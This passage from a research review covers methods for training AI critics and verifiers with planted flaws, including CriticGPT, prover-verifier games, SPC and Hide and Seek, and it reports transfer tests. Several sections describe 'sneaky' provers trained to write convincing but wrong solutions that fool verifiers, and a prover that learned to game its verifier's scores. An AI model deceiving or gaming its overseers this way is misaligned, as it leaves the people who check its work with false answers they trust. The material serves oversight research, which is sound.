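5. A second model learned to predict these overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write reviews that this model scored highly.

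The planted bug matters most in the fourth step, because the person who planted it knows at least one thing that a good review should mention. Someone comparing two reviews of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or what both reviews missed. Contractors agreed more often about which review was better when they had a description of a planted bug to refer to.

The researchers also trained critics only on reviews of unaltered code, with no planted bugs. These critics did far worse, both on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs. GPT-4, rather than people, scored this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics did worse because disagreement among the contractors gave them a less reliable score to learn from. If so, planted bugs helped mainly by making the scores reliable, and natural bugs scored just as reliably might have worked equally well.

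### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

Contractors from the same pool also reviewed some of the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Ordinary ChatGPT did too, so a model did not need training on planted bugs to outperform these reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' results mostly to the short time spent on each review, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

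CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT is better evidence that the training helps. By a rough extrapolation, a model without that training would need about 30 times as much computing power for its initial training to match CriticGPT.

The AI reviewers' advantage over people was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones. When the code contained a planted bug, contractors preferred the AI reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's review to a human one 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. Part of the drop is to be expected, because this test included only natural bugs that a person had found. These percentages also measure preference rather than how often the reviews caught the bug, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes in its discussion of CriticGPT, and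 a review can be preferred because it is clearer.

CriticGPT did specialise to some extent, as a sceptic would expect from practice on one source of flaws. Before the researchers added a search step that lengthened its reviews, it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. But even without that step, it caught more natural bugs than a model with a similar amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data, and more of its criticisms were right.

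The researchers also looked for artefacts by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the contractors are unlikely to have left obvious traces. Larger ones did better, either because they detected more of the bugs themselves or because they detected subtler traces.

### Answers that a person had rated flawless

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated flawless. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the review beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the review had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a review, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

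The 24% is a share of only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from re-rating flawless answers without that selection. The gap therefore suggests that CriticGPT directs people towards answers worth checking again, which is useful when reviewers are short of time. It doesn't show that CriticGPT found four times as many problems as a second human rater would have in the same answers. Contractors had also read the criticism before judging, and some may have given a lower rating because it was persuasive.

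About three in four of the flagged answers had no problem of that severity. Some of the complaints about these answers may have been correct but minor, and others were presumably false alarms.

### Invented bugs, and what people added

CriticGPT reported bugs that didn't exist, and raised trivial complaints, much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. For each program, they generated 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of:

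predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer reviews, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Changing the bonus therefore works much like changing a human overseer's criterion for reporting a flaw. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for producing ChatGPT's training data.

Running a critic several times creates the same trade-off. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* counts an item as flagged if any of several readings flags it. If each reading wrongly flagged 10% of sound programs, and the readings were independent, five readings together would wrongly flag 41% of them. Repeated readings by one model tend to overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but reporting only hits would still be misleading. The researchers therefore report false alarms as well.

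Both of CriticGPT's main test sets contained only code with known bugs. Raters could say whether a review included an invented problem, but the study does not report how often CriticGPT would reject a correct program.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some contractors edited reviews written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews people wrote unaided. Other contractors preferred the edited reviews to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time. Seeing an invented bug sometimes led trainers to make labelling mistakes. The study did not test whether working with CriticGPT made people better at reviewing without it.

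The critic also failed to help contractors judge harder code. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. Reviews from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. More computing power for the critic might have changed the result, because it wrote only one review of each solution, while the researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were difficult enough. The bugs were natural, so the failure is an important limit on the critic's success with planted ones.

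### The prover-verifier experiment

Kirchner and colleagues had a language model write the flawed solutions, using the game described in the theory section. The prover and the verifier practised on separate halves of a collection of school mathematics problems. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It practised on equal numbers of each, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
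2. The verifier then stayed fixed while the prover practised against it in both its roles, helpful and sneaky.

Both models returned to their original state before the next round. The verifier always got the same amount of training, and only the mixture of solutions changed. So if later verifiers were harder to fool, the cause was the flaws they had trained on rather than extra training.

These verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers and counted how many training steps each attack needed to succeed. Two of the three types of attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third type rewarded the prover only for a high score, and counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This procedure is close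 to the hardest test proposed in the theory section, in which the generator keeps searching for weaknesses after the overseer's training has stopped.

The attacks generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier's initial training had used a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attack worked within 8,000 steps once the first round was over. When it had used a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until the fifth round. Training against one kind of sneaky prover also made the verifier more resistant to provers trained with different rewards. But all the attackers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problem, so the result shows only that deceiving the verifier became harder.

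In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the verifier did not become more robust when it was as large as the prover. They suggest that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If that is right, a company that uses copies of one model both to write flaws and to catch them may benefit less from the training.

The researchers also ran a version without telling the prover to be sneaky. It learned to write whatever the verifier scored highly, and eventually most of its solutions were convincing but wrong. Verifiers trained on these solutions also became harder to fool in the same way, but only sometimes became better at resisting deliberately sneaky provers. An overseer likely to face deliberate deception may therefore benefit from practising on it.

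Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became confined to smaller parts of its solutions. When GPT-4 scored short portions of each wrong solution, the average score rose while the worst stayed low. But some mistakes were still crude. In one fourth-round solution, the prover calculated the days from 1 November to 28 February by subtracting 11 from 28, and got 14. The small verifier gave this solution a high score, so a flaw that fools a small model may be useless for training people.

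### What the human test measured

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people on whether solutions were correct, allowing 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved still more problems, but eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible.

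The people in this experiment had no training in finding flaws. The researchers didn't tell them whether their judgements were right, and limited each person to four hours partly to prevent learning. Their accuracy rose because the prover's solutions became easier to judge. The result supports training AI systems to show their work clearly, but it isn't evidence that planted flaws improve human overseers.

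The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. They became less accurate over the rounds, which suggests that the sneaky prover's flaws were getting harder for people to spot, as well as for the verifier. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning is unlikely to, since it would normally make people more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using a sneaky prover to make training material for critics, which the pilot makes plausible but does not establish.

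### SPC and single-step errors

The prover-verifier experiment did not record where each mistake was. *SPC* ("self-play critic"; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the location known by altering one step of a mathematical solution at a time. Two copies of the same small language model acted as generator and critic. The generator took a correct step, chose one of five common types of error and rewrote the step to include it.

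The researchers then had to confirm that the new step was wrong, but a reasoning step can't be checked with a test suite. So they had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They counted the alteration as an error only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

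This strict rule discards real mistakes that the model sometimes corrects. It could also accept a sound step that leads the model into an approach too difficult for it to finish. Some check of this kind was still necessary because only 21.5% of the untrained generator's alterations ruined the solution. Training raised this to 33.6%. When the researchers trained the generator without penalising harmless alterations, the share fell to 12.1%.

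The critic judged a mixture of confirmed errors and sound steps. It gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong one, while the generator gained a point when the critic missed an error. The researchers then tested the critic on human-labelled solutions with natural errors. Its average score on one collection, ProcessBench, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of the game and 77.7% after two.

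The published results on two other collections, PRM800K and DeltaBench, make it possible to calculate d′. The critic's initial training had used examples from PRM800K, while DeltaBench contains much longer solutions than any the critic had trained on.

| | PRM800K: hits | False alarms | d′ | DeltaBench: hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.26 |
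| After one round | 86.1% | 40.6% | 1.32 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 0.46 |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.54 |

On DeltaBench, practice improved the critic's discrimination even though it caught fewer errors afterwards. False alarms fell by twice as much as hits, and d′ doubled, although it remained low. Judging by the hit rate alone would have made the training look harmful. On PRM800K, the first round lowered the critic's criterion for flagging errors and the second raised it again, but discrimination improved throughout.

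This is some of the best evidence that training on planted flaws helps a critic find natural ones, because people labelled the test items and half of the items were sound. The evidence would be stronger if it included a comparison critic trained for just as long on natural errors.

Training on data from a poorly matched opponent made the critic worse. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from that pairing lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers then paired the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and used that data to reach the final score of 77.7%. A critic seems to learn little from flaws it nearly always catches, and too many of them may encourage it to rely on narrow habits.

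The critic also helped other models solve problems by rejecting bad steps as they worked. A larger Qwen model, taking a majority vote over five attempts, improved from 82.0% to 85.2% on the MATH500 problems. It also went from 16.7% to 23.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

SPC succeeded with a generator and critic of equal size, whereas Kirchner and colleagues failed at equal sizes, but the two experiments measured different things. SPC's critic got better at judging ordinary solutions, while Kirchner and colleagues tested how long a verifier could withstand a new attack. SPC's critic also wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may have made it harder to exploit than a verifier that produced only a score. Nobody attacked the finished critic with a newly trained generator, so it may have had the same weakness.

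### Hide and Seek and misleading critics

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, had one small model play both hider and seeker. The hider wrote a solution with a subtle error, and the seeker wrote a diagnosis, which a separate model used to try to correct the solution. The seeker got a higher reward when the correction worked, and the hider when it failed. This rewards diagnoses that another model can use, which an accept-or-reject score does not.

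Five language models then tried to correct the hider's errors, using either their own diagnoses or the trained seeker's. The seeker's diagnoses raised the average success rate by 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate, for instance, rose from 35.6% to 67.0%.

The problems came from public collections, but the system's own hider produced the errors. The test therefore shows that the seeker became good at explaining errors made by the hider it trained with, but not whether it would do as well on natural ones. The seeker was also given the reference answer. Explaining why a solution differs from a known answer is easier than noticing an error when no answer is known, which is what an overseer usually has to do.

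The study is more informative about how to make good flaws. Zou and colleagues trained two other generators for comparison and sorted the errors by type. One generator was rewarded only for reaching a wrong answer, and in 31.9% of cases it reasoned correctly and then changed the final answer. The other was trained to score well with an automatic rater. In 94.6% of cases its solutions contained an obvious mistake or even a hint that something was wrong, apparently because the rater scored such solutions higher. Only 7.4% of the Hide and Seek errors had either weakness. Anyone using a model to plant flaws should read a sample of the flawed work before giving it to trainees, because a high score from an automatic rater doesn't mean the flaws are subtle.

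In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in the criticism instead of the work. After a model solved a problem, it received a comment from either a helpful critic, which pointed out the mistake in a wrong solution, or a misleading critic, which invented a mistake in a right one. The model wasn't told which kind of critic it had, and its reward depended on ending up with the right answer.

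After two rounds, one model's accuracy on the harder set of problems rose from 49.4% to 51.7%, and Wang and colleagues also report better detection of errors in individual steps. The gain in accuracy is small, but the design gives a model practice at rejecting false alarms, which most of the earlier training schemes did not. It might also suit people who have to stick to a correct judgment while a chatbot argues against it.

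### Code reviewers in 2026

McAleese and colleagues hoped that models would eventually replace the contractors who planted bugs, partly because the contractors' bugs differed from those that language models make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) moves toward this with a generator trained on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it turns a repaired file back into a broken one. The generator has to choose where to put the bug and how to write it. A second version describes the intended bug in words, and another model then makes the change. Bugs made this way should resemble those that developers have found and fixed, but the training data can't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

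According to *PreciseCoder* (2026), the common practice of rewarding a code model whenever its final program passes a set of tests also teaches it to make larger edits and to find imaginary bugs in correct code. The researchers added a reward for small edits that fix the actual fault. The average edit shrank from 7–15 lines to 3, and the programs passed about as many tests as before. Although the models had trained only on single-line bugs, they also resolved more problems in whole software projects.

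*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a training set that avoids the same problem by including correct programs. The researchers made 7,358 buggy programs by changing correct ones in a single place, and kept only those that failed a hidden test. Half of the 11,076 practice items were correct programs. To report a bug, the model had to supply an input that exposed it, much as learners do in BugSpotter. The model earned 0.3 points for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, r points for an input that exposed a bug, and nothing for an input that didn't.

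These rewards determine when the model should report a bug. Reporting one has a higher expected reward than calling the program correct only if the model's chance of supplying a valid input is greater than 0.3/r. That threshold is 30% when r is 1 and 60% when r is 0.5. A trainer can use the same calculation to set the points in a course for people, to discourage them from flagging everything.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) tests how hard planted bugs should be by training a nine-billion-parameter model on bugs planted in machine-learning programs. After training on bugs of every difficulty, the model resolved significantly more of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite than it had before. Models trained only on easy bugs, or only on hard ones, did worse than the untrained model. Badly matched training also did harm in *SPC*. However, repairing a program is easier than overseeing one in an important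 respect, because the model starts with a program known to be broken.

Planting flaws is less useful when tests can label a model's own mistakes. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) is trained on the results of running code. It helped a code-writing model reduce all seven types of failure studied, with the largest relative reduction (34%) in errors from misusing software libraries. But this training needs a runnable test for every problem. CriticGPT's contractors could create labelled flaws without such tests, which matters for essays, legal advice and other work that a computer can't test.

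The scale of this training is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to people. Someone who spent five minutes on each of the 11,076 programs in *Honesty Is a Race* would need about 920 hours. A person may learn more than a model from each explained example, but none of these experiments shows how many examples a person would need.

### Suspicious AI overseers

Practice with one style of work may not calibrate an overseer's criterion for another style. As reported earlier, Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* that elaborate accounts of how an AI system had checked its work made AI overseers reject more sound work, while d′ stayed about the same. This result is an average across five models, which differed widely.

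The table gives false-alarm rates for the three most affected models. The evidence consisted of restaurant reviews, each labeled with the restaurant it was about.

| Overseer | Unlabelled evidence: no account → most elaborate account | Labelled evidence: no account → most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

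With unlabelled evidence, the two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. With labelled evidence, the account made no significant difference to either model.

The overseers' most common explanation for rejecting sound work was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling removed that explanation, but the three susceptible models still became more suspicious as the account became more elaborate. They often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met every requirement. The length of the account can't explain the whole effect, because the longest version caused no more false alarms than the second longest. The effect seems to depend on how much checking is claimed in the account.

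One overseer, Qwen3-Next, reported almost the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected sound work (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted it (94.9), so its ratings were no use for picking out its false alarms. The researchers calculated that switching from no account to a detailed one would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

In this experiment, the evidence that exposed each error was always visible, and the models caught nearly all the errors. An elaborate account might still hide a subtler mistake. The researchers also had not trained the models on planted flaws for the study. The experiment's lesson for such training is that practice items should come with the same kinds of notes and records as the real work. A critic that practises on bare solutions could learn a suitable criterion and then fail to keep to it on real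 work.

### Errors that models share

Using one AI model to check another works poorly if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied cases in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is:

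p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. Some invented figures show how the two parts compare:

| Mistakes by each model | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, making one model more accurate helps more than making the pair less alike.

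The correlations in the table are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. The average was 0.36 for pairs from the same developer's family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Choosing models from different families only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

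These results suggest that if practice on planted flaws makes a critic more accurate, it should also reduce the errors the critic shares with the model it checks, even if the two models remain similar. However, the models in this study judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's work.

Checking answers for consistency can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

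Training on planted flaws has a similar blind spot. A generator told to introduce an error will usually introduce one that it can detect. If the generator and the critic both treat the same false claim as true, the generator won't plant it as an error, and the critic gets no practice at finding it. SPC and Hide and Seek are both open to this problem, because in each of them the generator and the critic started as the same model. A generator from another model family might help, but Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't help much. Mistakes that people have found in the model's own work would be a better source of training examples.

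## Tests of whether skill learned on artificial flaws carries over to natural ones

An overseer who does well on planted flaws may do badly on natural ones for three reasons. The overseer may have learned to spot artefacts of the planting process, which natural flaws lack. The practice may have covered too few kinds of flaw. Or flaws may have been far more common in the training material than in ordinary work, which teaches the overseer to flag work too readily. All three can produce the same low score, but they need different remedies, so a useful test has to distinguish them.

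He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, came close to doing this with an AI model that looks for bugs. One of the bugs they studied is using the wrong variable, as when a program adds `price` to `price` instead of adding `tax`. They trained the model on a set of functions, half of which contained a planted mistake of this kind, and then gave it three tests:

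1. The first test used new functions with bugs planted in the same way. The model was close to perfect.
2. For the second, the researchers swapped the planted bugs for real ones from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are flawed, fell by 7%. The hit rate fell by 56%.
3. For the third, they added a large amount of sound code, to make bugs about as rare as they are in real software. Precision dropped to 3%.

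Only prevalence changed between the second test and the third. The model was no worse at judging any one function, but it had far more sound functions to flag by mistake. Between the first test and the second, prevalence and the general category of bug stayed the same, so the drop in the hit rate must come from artefacts or from differences within the category. The program that planted the bugs picked wrong variables at random, whereas a programmer probably confuses variables with similar names or purposes, and those mistakes are harder to see.

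### Artefacts in images

Airport software that projects weapons into X-rays of bags often places them badly. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 projected images, with at least 12 officers rating each one. The officers judged that 24% of the images contained an artefact. Usually the object was in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or at an odd angle to the items around it. Unnatural colours and edges were rarely a problem.

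They also judged that 26% of the images showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on a tray. Somebody could really put a gun there, so this isn't strictly an artefact, but an attacker would avoid doing so. Finding such threats is therefore poor practice for finding the ones an attacker would choose. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of the two problems, including 8% of those where the software had projected the object into a bag and 65% of those where it had projected the object onto loose items in a tray.

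These ratings don't show that officers use artefacts to find threats. The raters had just been introduced to artefacts for an hour and could press a button to reveal where the projected object was. An officer at a checkpoint has a few seconds and no such button. There is some evidence, though, that the method of merging the images affects detection. In a small experiment, 12 officers had a higher hit rate and more confidence on images merged by the checkpoint software than on those merged by the training program X-Ray Tutor. The two methods produce slightly different colours. The checkpoint images may have given the threats away, or may just have made them easier to see. Either way, scores from two generators can't be assumed comparable until somebody has checked that they are. Artefacts can't fully explain the checkpoint scores, since officers with higher scores also found more of the real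 objects in covert tests.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more of the threats into bags, especially cluttered ones, where almost any position looks natural. They would still project some onto trays, because officers who never saw a threat there might stop looking. Another option is to combine the threats and bags in advance, so that a person can reject the bad images. That works only where officers can't see the actual bag, because they could notice that it doesn't match the screen.

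A generated medical image can look genuine and still be too easy to diagnose. Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, used a neural network to turn X-rays of healthy chests into X-rays showing disease. Five radiologists recognised the generated images as artificial only 53.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The radiologists then diagnosed 103 real X-rays and 103 generated ones.

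| Correct diagnosis | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No abnormality | 88.7% | 81.9% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the others are not. Myong and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to exaggerate large, distinctive features because these worked best on the network judging its images. A lung mass is small, so there was less to exaggerate. A trainee who practised on these images could become very good at diagnosing hearts that are more enlarged than those of most patients. Comparing how often untrained people catch the planted items and the natural ones would reveal this problem, which asking experts whether the planted items look real would miss.

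Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022), in *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, show how easily people can learn to spot an artefact. Nine cardiologists looked at ten maps of blood flow in the heart and judged whether each was real or generated. They were right 61% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. The researchers then told them that the generated maps were slightly blurred in colour, and when they repeated the test six months after the first, they were right 80% of the time. No group took the second test without this hint, so practice could have contributed, but the hint is the likelier explanation. If a course used generated maps as its diseased cases and real maps as its healthy ones, the same hint would improve a trainee's score without teaching any cardiology.

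### Artefacts in written solutions

In text, a trainer can look for artefacts with a classifier too weak to evaluate the work itself. Kirchner and colleagues did this in their prover-verifier experiment by training a very small model to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model correctly orders a randomly chosen pair with one solution from each prover. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

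By the end of the first round of training, the area under the ROC curve was close to 1. A model that small is unlikely to have been checking the mathematics, so the two kinds of solution must have differed in style. A verifier trained on them could have learned those differences too. In the last round, the area stayed near 0.5 throughout.

This improvement depended on how the researchers rewarded the prover. Under the more successful rule, any solution that the verifier scored below average earned −1, whether or not the prover had kept to its role. Training therefore pushed the sneaky prover strongly away from any style that the verifier had learned to score low. Under the other rule, which followed the theory more closely, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing. Its solutions remained easy to tell apart from the helpful prover's in every round,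 and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the two styles have separated, a verifier learns nothing about correctness from further examples, although they say they may not have tuned this version well.

A trainer could run the same check on a set of planted flaws before any person sees it. If a small classifier can separate the flawed items from the sound ones, the set needs more work. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the set is ready, because the classifier may miss subtler traces.

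In most of the schemes described so far, the generator alters only the items that it makes wrong, so any sign of alteration is a sign of a flaw. A course could also include sound items that the generator has changed harmlessly, so that trainees can't use signs of editing to identify flaws. In the payroll function, for example, the generator might rewrite `max(hours - 40, 0)` as an equivalent `if` statement. Untouched items are still necessary, because most real work is untouched and an overseer has to be able to leave it alone. Using several generators should help for a similar reason, since the habits of one are unlikely to help trainees spot flaws made by another.

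### Too few kinds of flaw

Practice can be free of artefacts and still help very little, because it covers only some of what goes wrong. Let s be the share of natural flaws that belong to the practised kinds. The overall hit rate is then:

H = s × H(practised kinds) + (1 − s) × H(other kinds)

Suppose an overseer initially detects 50% of flaws of every kind, and the kinds used in practice make up 40% of natural flaws. If practice raises detection of those kinds to 80% and doesn't change detection of the others, the overseer's overall detection rate rises to 62%. But the overseer would score 80% on a test that contained only the practised kinds.

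The overseer may also pay less attention to other kinds of flaw. If detection of those drops to 40%, the overall rate is only 56%, and if it drops to 30%, the overall rate is back at 50%, no better than before the course. Such a drop is quite possible, since code reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues overlooked an ordinary bug while searching for a security flaw.

The formula suggests that training could do better by covering more kinds of flaw or by teaching something that works on all of them. In this example, covering 70% of natural flaws would raise the overall rate to 71%, even if the overseer got no better at the kinds already covered.

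One way to cover more kinds of flaw is to pay people to find whatever currently fools a model, then train the model on what they found, often called red-team data. In an early controlled study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other such questions, but worse on a varied collection of questions from elsewhere. The formula predicts this result if the workers kept returning to a few weaknesses.

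In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues (2022) argued that such studies had stopped too early. Over 20 rounds, they had workers write examples to fool a model that kept improving at judging whether a statement follows from a passage. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set prepared by experts than models trained on examples that workers wrote without a model to fool. When a trick stopped working, workers had to find another, which made the examples more varied. Because all the examples concerned a small set of passages, the study doesn't show how far the benefit extends to new subjects.

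Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reported a partial success in 2022. Its researchers trained a classifier to detect story passages in which somebody gets injured, and contractors looked for injuries that it missed. Training on these examples roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool that helped them edit the text, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. Its performance on ordinary passages did not change. An employer might want either greater resistance to attack or better performance on everyday work.

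### Deliberate and accidental bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both plant bugs in real software projects and repair them. Afterwards, it solved 10.4 percentage points more of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified than before, and 7.8 points more of the problems in a harder collection. It also did better than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Practice on planted flaws can therefore carry over to natural ones, at least for repair.

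How much the model learned depended on how it planted the bugs. When the researchers asked for bugs without further instructions, it ended up making superficial one-line changes, which taught it little. They got better results by telling it to remove whole pieces of code and repair the surrounding code so that the program still ran, or to undo old changes recorded in the project's history. They also reused the model's failed repairs as new bugs, which are close to natural flaws because nobody planned them.

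The reward discouraged bugs that were too easy or too hard to repair. The model received 1 − 1.8s points for planting a bug, where s is now the share of attempts that repaired it, so a bug repaired in 20% of attempts earned 0.64 points. The model lost 0.8 points for a bug that was always or never repaired, and a full point for an invalid one. Training only on bugs left over from earlier rounds worked less well than continuing to make new ones. As in the red-team studies, a generator that keeps adapting seems to be more useful than a fixed collection.

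*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. The researchers told an AI coding agent either to introduce a subtle bug or to add a new feature without breaking anything. Whenever the agent broke something while adding a feature, they kept the result as an accidental bug. They then took a model already trained on about 5,600 successful repairs and trained it on about 1,200 more from a single source. The table shows how many of the SWE-bench Verified problems it solved.

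| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs from the agent | 49.9% |
| Bugs from an older automatic method | 50.5% |
| Bugs from people's past code changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs from the agent | 51.9% |
| A larger mixture, including accidental bugs | 54.6% |

Training on the deliberate bugs did not improve the score, while training on the accidental ones raised it by two points, or about ten problems out of 500. This small gain did not appear in a smaller model, which went from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same kind of training on accidental bugs. The mixture did best at both sizes, which supports combining several sources of flaws, although the mixture also contained more examples.

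It is also unclear whether these bugs were useful because they were accidental. They were harder to fix: the strong model that produced the repairs could fix 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones. They were also more varied. Most of the deliberate bugs involved a program losing track of its stored data, or changing data that another part of the program was still using. The instructions had suggested mistakes of this sort, such as sharing a list between two objects without copying it, so different suggestions might have produced a better range. The accidental bugs were also less natural than the deliberate ones in one respect. They came with a whole new feature and changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs and 1.2 for the real problems in the test.

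Together with Wei and colleagues' success, this suggests that the variety and difficulty of bugs matter more than whether someone introduced them on purpose. The easiest way for trainers to apply this is to count the kinds of flaw a generator produces, since instructing it to be subtle doesn't ensure that the flaws are varied.

Both studies measured repair, so the model knew that something was broken and had a description or a test to work from. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tested seven models without such help, on software projects containing 4,068 bugs in all, and gave them no information about where the bugs were. The best model fixed 4.7% of them. Finding the bugs was generally harder than fixing them, so a model can become much better at repair and still be a poor overseer.

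Real code also increasingly contains mistakes by both people and AI models. For *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) built a collection of programs with a human bug, a bug planted by a language model, or both. In a trial on 135 difficult programs, a model repaired the ones with both bugs least often, and it repaired none of those written in C++. The researchers think the two bugs may hide or worsen each other. But a program with two bugs needs two successful repairs, so it would be harder to fix even if the bugs did not interact.

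In that study, nobody trained on the collection, but it would suit a test of transfer. One group could practise on the bugs made by humans and another on the planted ones, and both could then take a test containing both kinds. Someone would first have to confirm that each planted bug does harm, because the researchers checked only that the altered programs were valid code.

### When the errors match and the skill still doesn't transfer

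Covering the right kinds of flaw may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to detect their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions in the training data contained planted errors. For example, a solution might give the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 as 106,252 instead of 96,252. The next line flagged a mistake, and the line after that gave the right sum.

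The researchers had studied the models' own multiplication errors and designed the planted ones to match. To check the match, they took 100 solutions with natural errors for each model and ran the generator 10,000 times at the point where each error occurred. The generator reproduced the exact error at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. Few courses for people could match natural errors that closely.

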